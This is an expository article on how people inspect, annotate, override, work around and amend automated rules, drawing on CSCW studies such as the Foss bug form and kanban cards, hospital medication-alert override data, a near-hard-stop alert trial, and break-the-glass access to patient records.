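# How people inspect, override and amend the automated rules that govern them

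## Rules that coordinate work, and why people must sometimes depart from them

An automated rule is an instruction that a computer program applies to case after case without a person deciding each one. Hospitals use such rules to warn nurses about prescriptions, shops use them to reorder stock, lenders use them to turn down applicants, and delivery companies use them to suspend couriers. Sooner or later a case comes up that the rule's makers did not foresee, and the people who live under the rule are often the first to notice. Depending on the system, they may be able to read the rule and rewrite it, or they may only be able to obey it or find a way round it.

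Much of what researchers know about rules that coordinate work comes from watching people use paper. Since the 1980s, a field called computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) has studied how people work together and how computers might help them. When one person's task depends on another's, somebody also has to fit the two together by settling who does what and by when, and sorting things out when a part arrives late. The field calls this extra effort *articulation work*. Two colleagues at neighbouring desks do it by talking, mostly without noticing. A few dozen people in several departments cannot manage by talk alone, so they tend to put some of it on paper.

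In 1996, Kjeld Schmidt and Carla Simone defined a *coordination mechanism* as a protocol imprinted on an artifact. The *protocol* is the set of agreed procedures and conventions for who does what, when, and what follows. The *artifact* is the lasting object that carries them, such as a form, a card or a computer program. Both are necessary, because a form cannot coordinate work unless people agree on how to use it, and an unwritten agreement is hard to consult when two people remember it differently.

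COMIC's *Social Mechanisms of Interaction* (1994), the report of a European research project, says that the project's researchers first defined the mechanism as a device that regulates the work by itself. When they looked at real forms and charts, almost none fitted this definition, because people do all the carrying, reading and interpreting of paper. So they made the protocol the core of the definition and left open how much of it people carry out and how much a machine does, which allowed the definition to cover both a ring binder and a workflow program.

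### A bug report form that its users wrote

Foss Electric, a Danish manufacturer, makes instruments that measure the quality of farm products. Its S4000 project aimed to build an instrument for testing raw milk that combined functions previously spread over several machines. The software grew to some 200,000 lines. Foss's programmers were used to working alone or occasionally in pairs, but the S4000 put eleven of them on one integrated system. As Schmidt recounts in *Of maps and scripts* (1999), shared offices and design meetings were soon no longer enough to coordinate the work. The programmers lost track of the project's state and, at the worst point, nearly abandoned the goals of the software design.

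They dealt with this by using a form. A tester who found a bug filled in a new one with their initials, the date, a description of the bug and a first guess at its cause. The form then went to the *spec-team*, three designers who worked out which part of the software was probably to blame and who was responsible for it, and set a deadline for fixing the bug. They also ranked the bug as catastrophic, essential or cosmetic, and could postpone or reject the report. The form went next to the responsible designer, who corrected the bug, listed the files they had changed and reported back to a colleague who verified corrections and assembled the software.

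Each bug had exactly one original form. Whoever held it had to act next, so its location showed whether the bug was waiting for a diagnosis, a correction or a check. A ring binder gave an overview of the bugs in seven sections: one for the uncorrected bugs of each severity, and one each for postponed bugs, rejected bugs, corrected bugs that nobody had yet verified, and finished bugs. While an original was still being passed around, the binder held a copy. One of the designers kept the binder up to date in the room where the whole software team worked, and managers looked through it to follow progress. It was harder to reach for testers from other departments, such as marketing.

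Schmidt attributes this success to two physical facts about the sheet. Its arrival on a designer's desk gave that designer a job, under rules that everybody already knew. Anything written on it stayed there for the next person, who did not need to have been present at any earlier conversation. The sheet thus turned a general rule ("designers correct the bugs in their own modules") into an instruction to a particular person on a particular day.

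Schmidt credits the form with easing the crisis, which is plausible, though there was no comparable project without the form to test this against. Carstensen and Sørensen (1996), who studied the same company, argue more generally in *From the social to the systematic* that people in large design projects adopt systems of this kind because scattered work is complex to coordinate. The S4000 project fits that account well, since the programmers had managed without a form while they worked alone or in pairs.

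### Why people depart from a rule they accept

The designers wrote the protocol themselves and badly needed it, but no protocol could have covered everything, partly because no wording describes an action completely. People who write rules also deliberately leave out details that are irrelevant or that somebody can settle better later. The bug form, for example, had a space for the responsible designer but no instructions for finding the fault. Schmidt argues that, however carefully a rule is written, circumstances will at some point fall outside the range it was designed for.

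CSCW researchers agree that rules sometimes don't fit, but they have disagreed about what this implies for ordinary days, when the rule does fit. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied an accounting office in which two clerks faced an unpaid bill and a missing purchase order. The delivery record listed eight items and the paid invoices on file seemed to cover only two, but the supplier was asking for payment for only two more. The clerks eventually noticed that one invoice lacked its first page, and worked out that the company had already paid for the other four items. They then paid the bill and completed the file so that it looked as the procedure required. Suchman concluded that the procedure specified what a finished file should look like, but the clerks worked out the steps for getting there themselves. She later compared plans to maps, which travellers consult but are not steered by.

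Schmidt accepts her account of that episode but objects to how others used it. The file was already broken when the clerks opened it, so the episode shows how people use a procedure when it has failed. We can learn little from it about the many files that went through without trouble. With those, he argues, a rule often works more like a *script*, which people follow step by step without stopping to ask whether they should. Pilots go through a pre-takeoff checklist this way, as its designers intended, since a pilot who reconsidered each item might leave one out.

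His main evidence comes from a factory, Repro Equipment, which used *kanban* cards to coordinate the making of its cabinets. Every container of parts carried one card. When workers further down the line had used up the parts, they sent the card back to the worker who made them, as an order for another batch of fixed size. Nobody was to make a part without a card. The scheme can absorb small swings in demand, but Repro's swings were large. If the factory ran out of a part that only a rare model needed, the worker who received the card had to make a new batch, even though the part might lie unused for months while urgent orders waited for the same machines.

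The workers dealt with this by tampering. A fork-lift driver who had heard about a rush order would keep the card for the rare part in his back pocket for a while. Others ordered a batch before the container was empty, or made more or fewer parts than the card specified. When managers found out, they were delighted, and the chief executive said that without these workers the firm would have gone bust long ago.

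Schmidt is interested in how little the workers changed. They held back one card without switching the system off, and once the card was back in circulation the normal rule applied again. The rest of the time they made the parts specified on the cards without deliberating, because the scheme spared them the hopeless task of working out every part's priority themselves. Most departures from a rule seem best understood this way, as exceptions made by people who otherwise depend on it. The driver also knew that a rush order had come in and what the managers wanted the cards to achieve, neither of which was on the card.

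The factory case shows that breaking the letter of a rule can be competent work, but it does not show how often. It is a single case that ended well, and the chief executive tells the story with approval. Schmidt does not report how many pocketed cards left somebody short of parts.

### What paper allowed, and what software takes over

The S4000 designers had the same kind of freedom as the fork-lift driver. The form and the binder were in plain view, and anyone on the team could learn the rules by reading the written procedures or asking a colleague. Someone had to carry the sheet to each step, and could hold it back for an hour or talk to the tester first. A tester could even skip the form and tell the designer about the bug across the room. But then the bug would be missing from the binder, the spec-team would have had no say in its priority, and a colleague could ask for an explanation.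 People were free to deviate, but they had to answer to others who knew the work well enough to judge their reasons.

Paper also had drawbacks, and there was a good case for moving the form into software. Somebody had to copy, carry and file every form, and the testers in marketing could not see the binder from their desks. *Let's Talk About Bugs!* (Carstensen, Sørensen and Tuikka, 1995) concludes from the Foss study that this kind of testing needs computer support for classifying bugs from several places, routing information to the right people and keeping an overview.

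A program of this sort incorporates what COMIC calls "aspects of the protocol", so that a change one person makes reaches the others automatically. Only part of the protocol moves into the program. That part is the *computational protocol*, and the rest, which remains in people's heads and habits, is the *social protocol*. At Foss, the designers had written down some of their rules as official procedures, while others were conventions that grew up during the project. A programmer who built the system from the written procedures alone would leave out the conventions, probably without knowing they existed.

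Suppose the S4000 team had computerized its form in this way, and the program sent each report to the designer listed for the faulty module as soon as the spec-team saved its diagnosis. With the paper form, a spec-team member who took the sheet to the designer's desk and found the designer absent would have given it to someone else. The program would send the report to the listed designer even if that person was on holiday. The team would still have its convention for absences, but no one would have a chance to apply it. A newcomer who learned the job from the screen would see only the computational part and assume that was the whole job.

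Schmidt describes a protocol on paper as a norm that people follow unless they have a good reason not to, one they can defend to colleagues. The protocol does not cause their actions, whereas an instruction in a program does cause what happens next. A user with a good reason to depart from the instruction can therefore do so only if someone designed the program to allow it.

The COMIC researchers anticipated part of this problem. They wanted people to be able to leave parts of a computerized mechanism undefined, so that nobody would have to specify more than the work required. In CSCW, *malleability* is the degree to which a mechanism's users can define, bend and change its rules. The field's standard example of too little malleability is The Coordinator, an office message program from the 1980s.

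### Who is under the rule, and what they can do about it

People can have two roles in relation to an automated rule. An *operator* works with and acts on the system's output, as a nurse does with a warning, a judge with a risk score or a stock clerk with a suggested order. A *decision subject* is the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant or a courier whose account the company suspends. The distinction matters because operators usually have a screen, some training and colleagues to ask, while a decision subject may have only a letter with the result. A courier can be both, as an operator when following a delivery route chosen by a program and as a decision subject when the same company's software rates the courier's work. The S4000 designers were in a similar position, since the form they used to coordinate repairs also attached names and deadlines to their own mistakes.

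Someone in either position might do five things about a rule, which the S4000 form can illustrate. To *inspect* the rule is to find out what it is and how it applies to a case, as a designer did by reading the procedure and opening the binder. To *annotate* it is to attach a note that leaves the outcome unchanged, such as a remark that the severity ranking looks too low. To *override* it is to depart from it in one case, with permission, and leave the rule unchanged, as a designer would if the procedure let them hand a single bug back to the spec-team. To *work around* it is to depart from it in a way the system does not provide for and often does not record, like the tester who reports a bug across the room. To *amend* it is to change it lastingly for later cases, for example by adding a fourth grade of severity to the form.

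Real actions do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. When the fork-lift driver pocketed the card, it was at first a workaround, because the card system had no provision for it. Once the managers knew and approved, it came close to an override. It never became an amendment, because the old rule still applied to the next card.

Software teams still do the spec-team's work, now called *triage*, when they decide whether to fix a bug, when to fix it and who should do it. Dittrich and Begum (2024) observed one team's meetings and studied its bug reports for *What happens in Triage?*. They note that research on triage has concentrated mainly on automating it with machine learning. That would replace the spec-team's judgement with a *learned model*, a program whose decision rule nobody wrote. An algorithm fits the rule to data, such as thousands of old bug reports and the names of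 the people who dealt with them. A designer who disagrees with a written rule can point to the line that is wrong and propose another, but a learned model may contain no such line, only a large set of numbers that together produce a prediction. Changing how it treats one kind of bug usually means changing the data or the training, which can affect other bugs in ways that are hard to foresee.

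## Reading a written rule and leaving notes on it

In the imagined computer version of the S4000 form, the program has just sent a report to a designer who is on holiday. To do something about this, a tester needs to know the rule that each report goes to the designer listed for the faulty module. The tester also needs to know that the report is unopened in the absent designer's queue, and why the program sent it there, because the mistake could be in the list of designers or in the spec-team's diagnosis. Finally, the tester needs to know who can change the list. A tester who lacks any of this information can still complain, but may complain about the wrong thing or to the wrong person.

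People using the paper form could find most of the answers in the office, but a program shows them only what its designers thought to put on the screen.

### A rule in the terms of the work

Schmidt and Simone turned this concern into a design requirement in Proposition 22 of their 1996 paper. A protocol in software must be *perspicuous*, meaning that the people who work under it can access it and understand it in the terms of their own work. Malleability depends on this, since people can't sensibly change a rule without knowing what it does now.

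Publishing the source code would meet only half of the requirement. The code for the routing rule might look up a number in one table, match it against a second table and write the result into a field called "owner". A programmer could work out that this means "give the bug to the designer responsible for the module", but the tester probably could not, even though they know what a module and a responsible designer are. The code also applies to every report, so it does not show how far a particular report has got, and it seldom includes who in the company may change it.

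Simone and Divitini (1997), in *Ariadne*, describe a notation built from elements such as roles, tasks and resources, which they chose because these make sense to the people doing the work. The notation keeps the role that a rule names, such as "responsible designer", separate from the person filling that role in a given case, so it can express both the rule and its present state. Every mechanism also has two entries, "defined by" and "adapted by", which specify who may write or modify it and under what policy. Their worked example shows that such a rule can be written down, but not whether office staff would find it easy to read.

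Even a reader who understands the code can miss what is wrong with a rule. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) examined the alerts that doctors and nurses saw at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. One alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. It kept appearing for patients on carvedilol, which most doctors consider a beta blocker, because the system filed that drug under a separate class, "alpha/beta blockers", which the rule did not include. A doctor who looked up the rule would have found the words "beta blocker" and seen nothing wrong.

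Another Partners alert concerned digoxin, a heart drug that is riskier when a patient's potassium is low. It warned that the patient's potassium was below 3.0 or had not been measured in the last 90 days. Doctors were baffled to see this warning next to normal potassium results. The alert also fired whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which means that the blood cells in the sample had burst. The warning was in clear medical English, but it gave two possible grounds without indicating which applied. Showing the value that the program had read would probably have cleared up the confusion.

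People sometimes need to know what triggered a rule even when the program followed it exactly. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists a hospital alert about suicidal thoughts that fired if a diagnosis such as depression appeared anywhere in the patient's problem list, even if the patient had come in for something else. A nurse who can see which entry triggered the alert can judge it in seconds. A program that applies a written rule can always show which conditions it found true, whereas a learned model's output is harder to explain.

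### Control without an overview

The *kanban* cards that Toyota made famous, and that Repro Equipment used, show that people can have plenty of control over how a rule is applied while seeing very little of the situation it is applied to. A worker can hold a card back or send it early, but the card shows only that somebody further down the line has used up a container. It does not show why the parts were used so fast, how many other cards are coming, or which urgent orders are waiting for the same machine. Schmidt and Simone identify this lack of an overview as the scheme's weakness.

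Each person who handled an S4000 bug form added an entry below the earlier ones, so anyone who picked it up could see that a tester had reported the bug, that the spec-team had called it essential, and that a designer had corrected it but no one had verified the correction. A remark in the margin, such as a designer's doubt about the severity ranking, would have travelled with the form. It would not have changed the deadline, but the next people to handle the bug would have read it before acting.

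Annotation works best when everyone who needs the note has to look at the thing it is written on. In software, the note often goes into a separate field, and somebody has to decide who sees that field.

### What the software asks for

The largest body of evidence on this comes from hospitals, because their prescribing software collects millions of notes. When a doctor orders a drug that may react badly with another drug the patient takes, the software shows a *drug-drug interaction alert*. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert and go ahead, and many systems then ask for a reason. That reason is an annotation, because it changes neither the order nor the rule.

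Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, list the usual purposes of asking doctors why they overrode an alert. A written reason may protect the doctor if the patient is harmed and somebody sues, and it may save the pharmacist a phone call. Having to justify the order may make the doctor reconsider it, and the collected reasons may help somebody improve the alerts. These purposes need different readers, and making the doctor reconsider needs none. A hospital can therefore prompt doctors to reconsider and keep a record for their legal defence even if nobody opens the database of notes.

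Software can ask for the reason for an override as free text or as a choice from a list. Free text lets people write what they mean, but most people don't use it. In the primary care practices covered by *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, providers typed an explanation for only 18 of 496 overrides. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found free text in under half a percent of overrides at two Saudi hospitals, and about two-thirds of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". The list at these hospitals was not much more informative. Users picked its most popular option, "physician approved override", for 43% of all overridden alerts, and that option shows only that a physician overrode the alert.

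A better list of reasons seems to help. In *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 20 prescribers work through simulated orders using an old design with a free-text field for override reasons and a new one with a menu. The prescribers gave more clinically appropriate reasons with the menu, by a median of three. The new design also changed when prescribers had to give a reason and how they moved through the screens, so the menu may not account for all of the improvement. Three prescribers at first thought the new layout did not let them override the alert at all.

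### What two million reasons contained

Wright's co-author Sittig recalled in *Drug-Drug Interaction Override reasons* that every organization in an earlier project had a different list of allowable override reasons, and that two colleagues had separately asked for the "best set". Wright's team therefore collected figures from ten US health care organizations for all of 2016. Each site counted its interaction alerts, the overrides and how often users chose each reason on its list. The researchers then sorted the reasons into categories by hand.

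The sites reported 3,096,348 alerts. Users overrode about nine in ten of them (discussed under overrides) and gave 2,010,806 coded reasons. Across all ten sites, the lists contained 177 different reasons, which fell into twelve categories.

| Category | Example from a site's list | Times chosen | Sites offering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | "Will monitor patient for interaction" | 795,990 | 5 |
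| Not clinically significant | "Inaccurate warning" | 411,782 | 9 |
| Benefit outweighs risk | "No good alternative" | 365,734 | 9 |
| Patient tolerated previously | "Patient tolerated before" | 117,923 | 5 |
| Dose adjusted | "Dosage appropriately adjusted" | 101,593 | 3 |
| Not related to drug interactions | "Patient is NOT pregnant" | 84,911 | 7 |
| Not the recipient's responsibility | "Defer to pharmacist" | 52,886 | 4 |
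| Not ordering a medication | "Entering an historical medication" | 51,570 | 2 |
| Agreement, though overridden | "Order this agent, will stop other drug" | 11,969 | 3 |
| See comments | "Other (free text)" | 8,387 | 3 |
| Order is urgent | "Emergency" | 5,220 | 4 |
| Error in data | "Error in data" | 2,841 | 2 |

One site supplied about two-thirds of all the reasons in the study, so the totals largely reflect that site rather than the country. It was one of two sites that required a reason. At the other eight, where reasons were optional, users gave one for a little over a third of overrides. The number of options offered does not explain why response rates differed. Users gave a reason for about 12% of overrides at the site with 100 options, and for 82% and 8% at the two sites with three options.

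Of the 177 reasons users could choose from, 89 had nothing to do with drug interactions. Many sites used a single list for every kind of medication alert, in some cases because their software allowed nothing else, so a doctor warned about two drugs could reply that the patient was not pregnant. Users chose these irrelevant reasons almost 85,000 times. Wright and colleagues take this as proof that people do not always pick a reason they believe, and suspect that many click on the first item or a random one to get on with the order. It's hard to say how much this affects the larger categories, because careless choices there can't be distinguished from considered ones.

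Subject to that caution, about a fifth of the reasons were classed as disputing the alert, such as "Inaccurate warning" and "This alert is NOT useful". The study has no data on which drugs were involved, so it cannot show which of these complaints were right. The hospitals have that information, and Wright and colleagues recommend using these reasons to find alerts to improve or switch off.

A doctor who chooses "will monitor", the most common category, promises to do something, such as order extra blood tests, but the software only logs the promise. The doctor must close the alert and order the tests separately, and may forget. Only one site had built alerts that let users order the precaution directly, and only for a few interactions.

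### Who reads the answer

With some override reasons, the user leaves the decision to somebody else. About 2.6% of the reasons in Wright's study were in the category that covers "Defer to primary physician", "Defer to pharmacist" and similar answers, though that category also includes orders that simply followed an approved treatment plan. Other users often cannot see override reasons, and the systems did not necessarily pass a deferral on to the person it named. A doctor may therefore believe that the pharmacist is looking into a drug interaction when the pharmacist does not know that anyone asked.

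People show the same habit when they write in their own words. In six of the 18 typed explanations in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians wrote that another provider had recommended the drug. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which studied an alert about blood pressure in kidney patients, also found that deferral to another physician was a common theme in 98 comments. People seem to write these comments as if to a colleague.

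When a colleague does read the notes, they are only sometimes useful. According to *Doctors override automated alerts on potential drug interactions*, only 43% of the reasons prescribers gave for overriding critical alerts helped pharmacists judge whether the order was appropriate. When overrides with no reason are included, only 20% had a note that pharmacists could use this way. Still, a second reader can change a patient's care. At the teaching hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, pharmacists reviewed overrides of very severe alerts and made recommendations in 3.2% of cases. Prescribers accepted about four in five of those recommendations.

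A pharmacist who catches a bad order helps one patient, but the alert will keep firing on the same grounds. A note can affect the rule only if it reaches the people who maintain it. Partners collected override comments for audit, but for a long time they didn't reach those people. A student researcher reading through the overrides noticed by chance how angry some of the comments were, including one doctor's "you are stupid" in response to the beta blocker alert.

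Aaron and colleagues then checked whether the doctors' angry comments were justified. Of the 282 rules that had fired between May 2015 and March 2017, 120 had received at least ten comments. For each of these, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic, and a second reviewer checked the findings. They judged 62 rules broken and another 13 in need of improvement, together more than a quarter of the 282. The threshold for "broken" was low, since one alert that contradicted the rule's stated logic was enough. However, the method could not find faults in rules that nobody had commented on.

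### When a note has an effect

The Partners comments averaged 25 characters, and one such as "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" does not explain what is wrong with the rule. They were still useful because the reviewer could see which alert each comment responded to, open that patient's chart and look up the rule's logic. Another alert was wrong because the cyclosporine in question was an eye drop. A menu choice such as "Inaccurate warning" would have shown the reviewer that someone disagreed with that alert, but not why. A menu may therefore suit a pharmacist in a hurry but be wrong for the person repairing the rule. Wright and colleagues recommend letting users give a coded reason, a comment or both.

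Someone also has to be assigned to read the comments. The share of a rule's alerts that drew a comment did not predict whether the rule was faulty, so a hospital can't find faulty rules by looking for the ones people comment on most often. Searching the comments for irritated words and punctuation worked better. Of the 20 rules it ranked highest, 16 had a fault, compared with about 12 expected from picking at random. But these 120 rules drew only about 55 comments a day, so Partners decided that people could read them all. The team that maintains the rules now gets a daily email with every comment from the past 24 hours and the cranky ones highlighted. Sharing comments more widely is riskier. Wright's team did not collect free text from its ten sites because earlier work had found confidential patient information, and sometimes passwords, in such fields.

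A note can help the current patient only if it reaches someone who can still stop or change the order. Wright and colleagues propose that a doctor who defers to a colleague must name that colleague, who would then have to review and approve the order. This would make the note a step in the protocol, as an entry on the S4000 form was. They also want the people who maintain the rules to reply to feedback. That sounds sensible, since staff who never hear back have little reason to keep writing, but the study did not test it.

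Giving a reader the authority to edit a rule is only the start of repairing it. After the Partners team made the digoxin alert ignore results that were not numbers, the alert fired 474 times a week instead of 977. The team also excluded eye drops from the cyclosporine alert, but the rate at which it fired did not drop significantly. Hospital staff take on the further work in programmes such as Clickbusters, where they review alerts and revise or retire them.

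## Overriding a written rule in one case

Repairing a faulty alert helps later patients, but a doctor who encounters one while treating a patient needs a way to override the rule in that case.

### Stopping, skipping and going back

Schmidt and Simone argue in Propositions 20 and 21 of their 1996 paper that people who work under a protocol in software should have *local control*, which lets them change how it runs in the case in front of them without changing it for anyone else. Workers need to be able to suspend a step, bypass it, rewind to an earlier one, escape from the protocol, or restart it from a different point.

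In the imagined computer version of the S4000 form, if a designer was on holiday, a colleague could suspend the correction until the designer returned, which would stop the deadline from running. The spec-team could bypass its diagnosis when the cause was obvious, as with a misspelt word on the screen. A designer who opened the module and found the fault elsewhere could rewind the report to the spec-team. If three programmers had to work together to understand a bug, they could escape from the protocol to talk, correct the fault, and then restart the report at the verification step.

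Rewinding is particularly hard to build into software because the program may already have acted on the step people want to undo, for instance by sending out a deadline or updating a manager's overview.

Schmidt and Simone also want people to be able to start a protocol while parts of it are still unspecified, and fill these in as it runs. The spec-team might release a report with no designer's name on it and settle the name at the next meeting. This makes some overrides unnecessary, since a program can't send a report to the wrong designer if nobody has chosen one yet. But somebody has to notice the gap and fill it, or nobody will deal with the report.

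### Four ways past a rule

Hospital software seldom offers the whole range of operations. Most medication alerts only let users bypass them, and designs differ mainly in how much effort a bypass takes and what record it leaves.

| Design | What the user must do to go ahead | What the log can hold | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissible warning (soft stop) | Close the warning | The alert, the user and whether the order went ahead | Users close warnings without reading them |
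| Warning that requires a reason | Pick or type a reason | The same, plus the reason | Users enter whatever lets them continue |
| Hard stop | Drop the order or go outside the program | The blocked order, but often nothing about what the user did next | A patient who is an exception to the rule goes without treatment |
| Break-the-glass access | Declare a need, usually with a reason | Who opened which record, when and on what grounds | Staff use it routinely and nobody checks the log |

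A soft stop barely slows anyone down, which helps when the warning is wrong. But prescribing software can raise so many warnings that doctors develop "alert fatigue" and in effect ignore them, according to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system. The log entry is the same whether a doctor weighed the risk or clicked without reading, unless the software also records how long the warning stayed open.

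Requiring a reason is meant to distinguish between those two doctors, but it often doesn't. At the US Veterans Affairs hospitals, where the software required a reason for overriding a critical interaction alert, 53% of the responses were "no reason provided".

Hard stops, which block an order outright, are rare even for severe drug interactions. A hard stop prevents prescribers from clicking through out of habit, but its designers have to be confident that no patient will ever need the order.

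### A trial of a near hard stop

Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought most prescribing alerts had little effect because prescribers ignored them. In August 2006, he and his colleagues began testing a stronger design at two Philadelphia hospitals. Their alert concerned the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed, and Strom regards this as one of the very few drug interactions that research has shown to matter.

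The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, to two groups. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, a news report on the trial, when a clinician in the intervention group ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together, a window appeared with the message that the system could not process the order because of a significant interaction. The clinician could override this by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist and bypassing the ordering software.

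Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because it blocks the order unless the clinician confirms, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the order is needed. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

The researchers counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug that had triggered the alert within ten minutes. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts in the intervention group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%). The adjusted odds ratio for reordering was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33), so the effect was large even at the upper end of the interval.

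The trial nevertheless ended early, after about six months, because the near hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. The medical blogger doctorrw (2010) gives the details from the full paper in *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams*. (CPOE, or computerized physician order entry, is the software doctors use to place orders.) One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, although the hospital's infectious disease specialists had recommended it, and another never received it. Two patients got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three.

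The ethics board that stopped the trial had at first objected to it because its members thought the near hard stop was so obviously effective that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. They allowed the trial on condition that someone monitor it for harm, and that monitoring revealed the delays.

Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients whose treatment was delayed came to harm, whereas Strom told HealthExec that the intervention had "caused harm". He may have been counting the delays themselves as harm. Four cases are too few to estimate how often such a block would keep a patient from necessary treatment. As doctorrw points out, the trial also did not evaluate patients' outcomes, so its results don't show how many bleeds the block prevented.

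A related weakness of the ten-minute measure is that it counts every abandoned order as a success, even if the patient needed the drug. Doctorrw notes that doctors may prescribe the two drugs together if they check the patient's blood clotting often, which is easy in a hospital. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year at its hospitals still received both, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

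The alert's designers had foreseen one good reason for ordering the combination and provided a quick way to enter it. Any other good reason required a phone call. Every clinician in the group could make that call, so the four delays suggest that a permitted override can fail simply because it is inconvenient. After the trial, the two hospitals used a system in which ordering both drugs prompted a pharmacist to call the prescriber, so that they could discuss the particular patient without the prescriber having to start the conversation.

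### Emergency access to records

Blocking is even riskier when the rule controls who may open a patient's record. In *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to electronic records, Hystad (2014) contrasts hospitals with other places where safety depends on software, such as nuclear plants and air traffic control. Most of those systems refuse access when in doubt, but in health care the default is to allow it, because a doctor who can't see a record may give the wrong treatment.

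*Break-the-glass* access is the usual compromise between protecting patients' privacy and letting hospital staff open the records they need. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) defines it as access in which a clinician may override the normal controls in a true emergency but must give a justification, and the system logs the access for later review. A Swiss hospital doctor interviewed for *What's the best way to document information concerning psychiatric patients?* describes doing this to read a file from another department. A notice appears, the doctor states a reason, such as an emergency or a request for expert advice, and the system records the visit.

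A hard stop blocks an action until someone establishes that an exception is justified. "Breaking the glass" lets staff open a patient's record immediately and leaves the check until afterwards, so the patient does not have to wait for it. This protects privacy only if staff use the override rarely enough, and explain their reasons well enough, for a reviewer to spot misuse, such as someone looking up a neighbour.

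Neither condition held at the hospital whose access logs Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*. Staff used the exception mechanisms so often and so widely that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and the reasons recorded in many entries were ready-made or uninformative. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves, and about 45% of the system's users had done so.

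Snooping probably explains little of this. Eight years after Rostad and Edsberg's study, Hystad surveyed staff and system administrators and took reports from a hospital's record database. He found that the access rules still fitted the course of treatment poorly. Patients' moves between departments are hard to predict, so staff had to use exceptions extensively to keep patients safe. These exceptions produced long logs that nobody followed up systematically. Dishonest entries are hard to spot in such logs if thousands of honest staff also override the access rules every week.

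Rostad and Edsberg did find a use for the entries in which staff had explained themselves properly. These showed what access staff regularly needed, which gave the hospital a starting point for adding that access to the ordinary rules. Each addition leaves fewer exceptions to check.

A hospital can also require staff to break the glass for fewer kinds of records. At a hospital in Porto, Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues (2010), in *FROM LEGISLATION TO PRACTICE*, introduced the mechanism for genetic information, which Portuguese legislation protects, and analysed the logs to check whether it worked as intended. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, describe an addition in which the system emails, texts or phones a responsible person when someone breaks the glass, so that person can investigate whether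 the access was justified. This is practical only if there are few such messages, since a reviewer who gets hundreds a day will soon dismiss them, as doctors often dismiss drug alerts.

Automated medicine cabinets have an emergency override that lets a nurse take out a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order. According to a 2025 review, *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, many studies found that nurses used it more often than necessary, including when nothing was urgent. Causes included queues at the cabinet and confusion about which overrides the hospital permitted. One proposed remedy is to require nurses to state a medical indication for each override, which would also show administrators why nurses need it. Another is for doctors to write their prescriptions in time.

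### What an override rate can show

Logs make overrides easy to count, but the count alone is not enough to judge a rule or the people under it, because it doesn't show how many overrides were appropriate. In a 2014 study, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined alerts on about two million medication orders for outpatients. Prescribers had overridden 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 53%. The researchers reviewed a subset of the overrides and judged about half of that subset appropriate.

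Types of alert differ greatly in ways the averages don't show. HealthExec's *Study* reports that prescribers overrode 85.0% of suggestions to substitute a drug from the approved list, 79.0% of alerts based on the patient's age, 78.0% of those about kidney function and 77.4% of those about allergies. The similar override rates for kidney and allergy alerts don't show how often prescribers were right to override them. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, a summary of the same study, adds that 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney ones.

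A little algebra shows why the rate can't separate these situations. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are right for the patient, *a* the share of right alerts that doctors override, and *b* the share of wrong alerts that they override. The override rate *r* is then:

*r* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

The log shows *r* but not *p*, *a* or *b*. An *r* of 90% could mean that nine alerts in ten were wrong and doctors judged every alert correctly (*p* = 0.1, *a* = 0, *b* = 1). It could also mean that every alert was right and doctors carelessly overrode nine in ten of them (*p* = 1, *a* = 0.9).

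EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* describes a study of kidney alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2017 and 2018, after the hospital had moved to a commercial record system. Clinicians overrode all 37,100 alerts that advised a different dose and all 5,095 that advised against a drug. Reviewers judged that only 12.5% of the dose alerts were appropriate, and that 90.5% of the overrides of those alerts were.

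Someone who overrode every dose alert without reading it would have been right about 87.5% of the time, because so many of the alerts were wrong, so the 90.5% may not reflect good judgment by the clinicians. Clinicians who never accept an alert also override the ones that matter. The researchers identified five adverse drug events, four of which resulted from inappropriate overrides.

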